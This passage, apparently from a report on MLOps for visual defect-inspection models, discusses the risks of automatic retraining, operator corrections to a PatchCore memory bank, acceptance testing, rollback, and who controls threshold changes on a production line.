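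*SmartMLOps Studio* (2025) describes a design that flags a model for retraining when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25. The system can then retrain the model, test it again and install the new version without a person's approval. On an inspection line, a dirty lens could trigger this sequence. If the test images contained few difficult defects, the retrained model could pass even if it had become worse at finding them.

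Letting operators correct the detector directly carries a similar risk. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, a quality engineer who marks a false reject as "normal" adds pieces of that image to PatchCore's stored description of good parts. When the detector started with only ten images of good parts, such corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained detector and improved results for 12 of 15 products. Correcting missed defects had almost no effect, so the method mainly reduces false rejects. When detectors already had plenty of training data, results for one product got significantly worse.

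These experiments used the known correct answers as feedback, so the simulated engineer never made a mistake. A real engineer who marks a defective part as normal would teach the detector to accept similar defects. The method also recalculates the threshold after every correction, which can change the verdict on parts unrelated to the corrected image.

Each new version therefore needs an acceptance test and a comparison with the old version on defects the plant has already seen. Suppose the old and new models each miss 6 of 600 stored defects. Both have a 1% escape rate, but the new model may catch five of the defects the old one missed and miss five that the old one caught. Only a part-by-part comparison reveals these differences. Engineers must also keep the test images out of training. When the memory-bank experiment tested the detector on the same images used to correct it, AUROC rose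 towards a perfect score because the detector had memorized them.

Engineers also have to retrain the drift monitor on the same data and recalculate its control limits. Otherwise, it keeps measuring the distance from images that no longer represent what the classifier has learned. Erkinov recommends refreshing the reference images on a schedule because yarn and dye batches change. Comparing each new set with the original would show whether small updates have added up to a large change.

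*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a framework that stores every prediction with the version of the model that made it. This record helps when an update fails. If a faulty model runs for three days, the example line produces 300,000 suspect parts. If the plant has also saved the images and can trace each one to its part, engineers can run the previous model on those images and start by re-inspecting the parts on which the two versions disagree.

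To return to an earlier version, the plant needs to restore the old model, threshold, image-processing software and camera settings together, because an old model with a new threshold is an untested combination. Going back also fails if conditions have changed since. For example, a model trained under an old lamp won't work properly under a new one, so the plant still needs a way to return to manual inspection.

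Changes to the threshold need the same control as a new model, because they take seconds and their benefits are easier to see than their costs. For example, an operator with a full reject bin might raise the threshold, lowering the false-reject rate from 2% to 1% but raising the escape rate from 1% to 2%. The plant immediately saves 5.6 hours of re-checking a day, worth about €167. But one more defective part also escapes each day, unseen at the station, and costs €500 in the earlier example.

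Mascha makes operators responsible for the equipment and leaves retraining to process engineers and domain experts. A plant could divide control of the threshold similarly. Operators could stop the station or send all parts to manual inspection at any time, but raising the threshold would require a quality engineer's approval and a new test on the stored defects.
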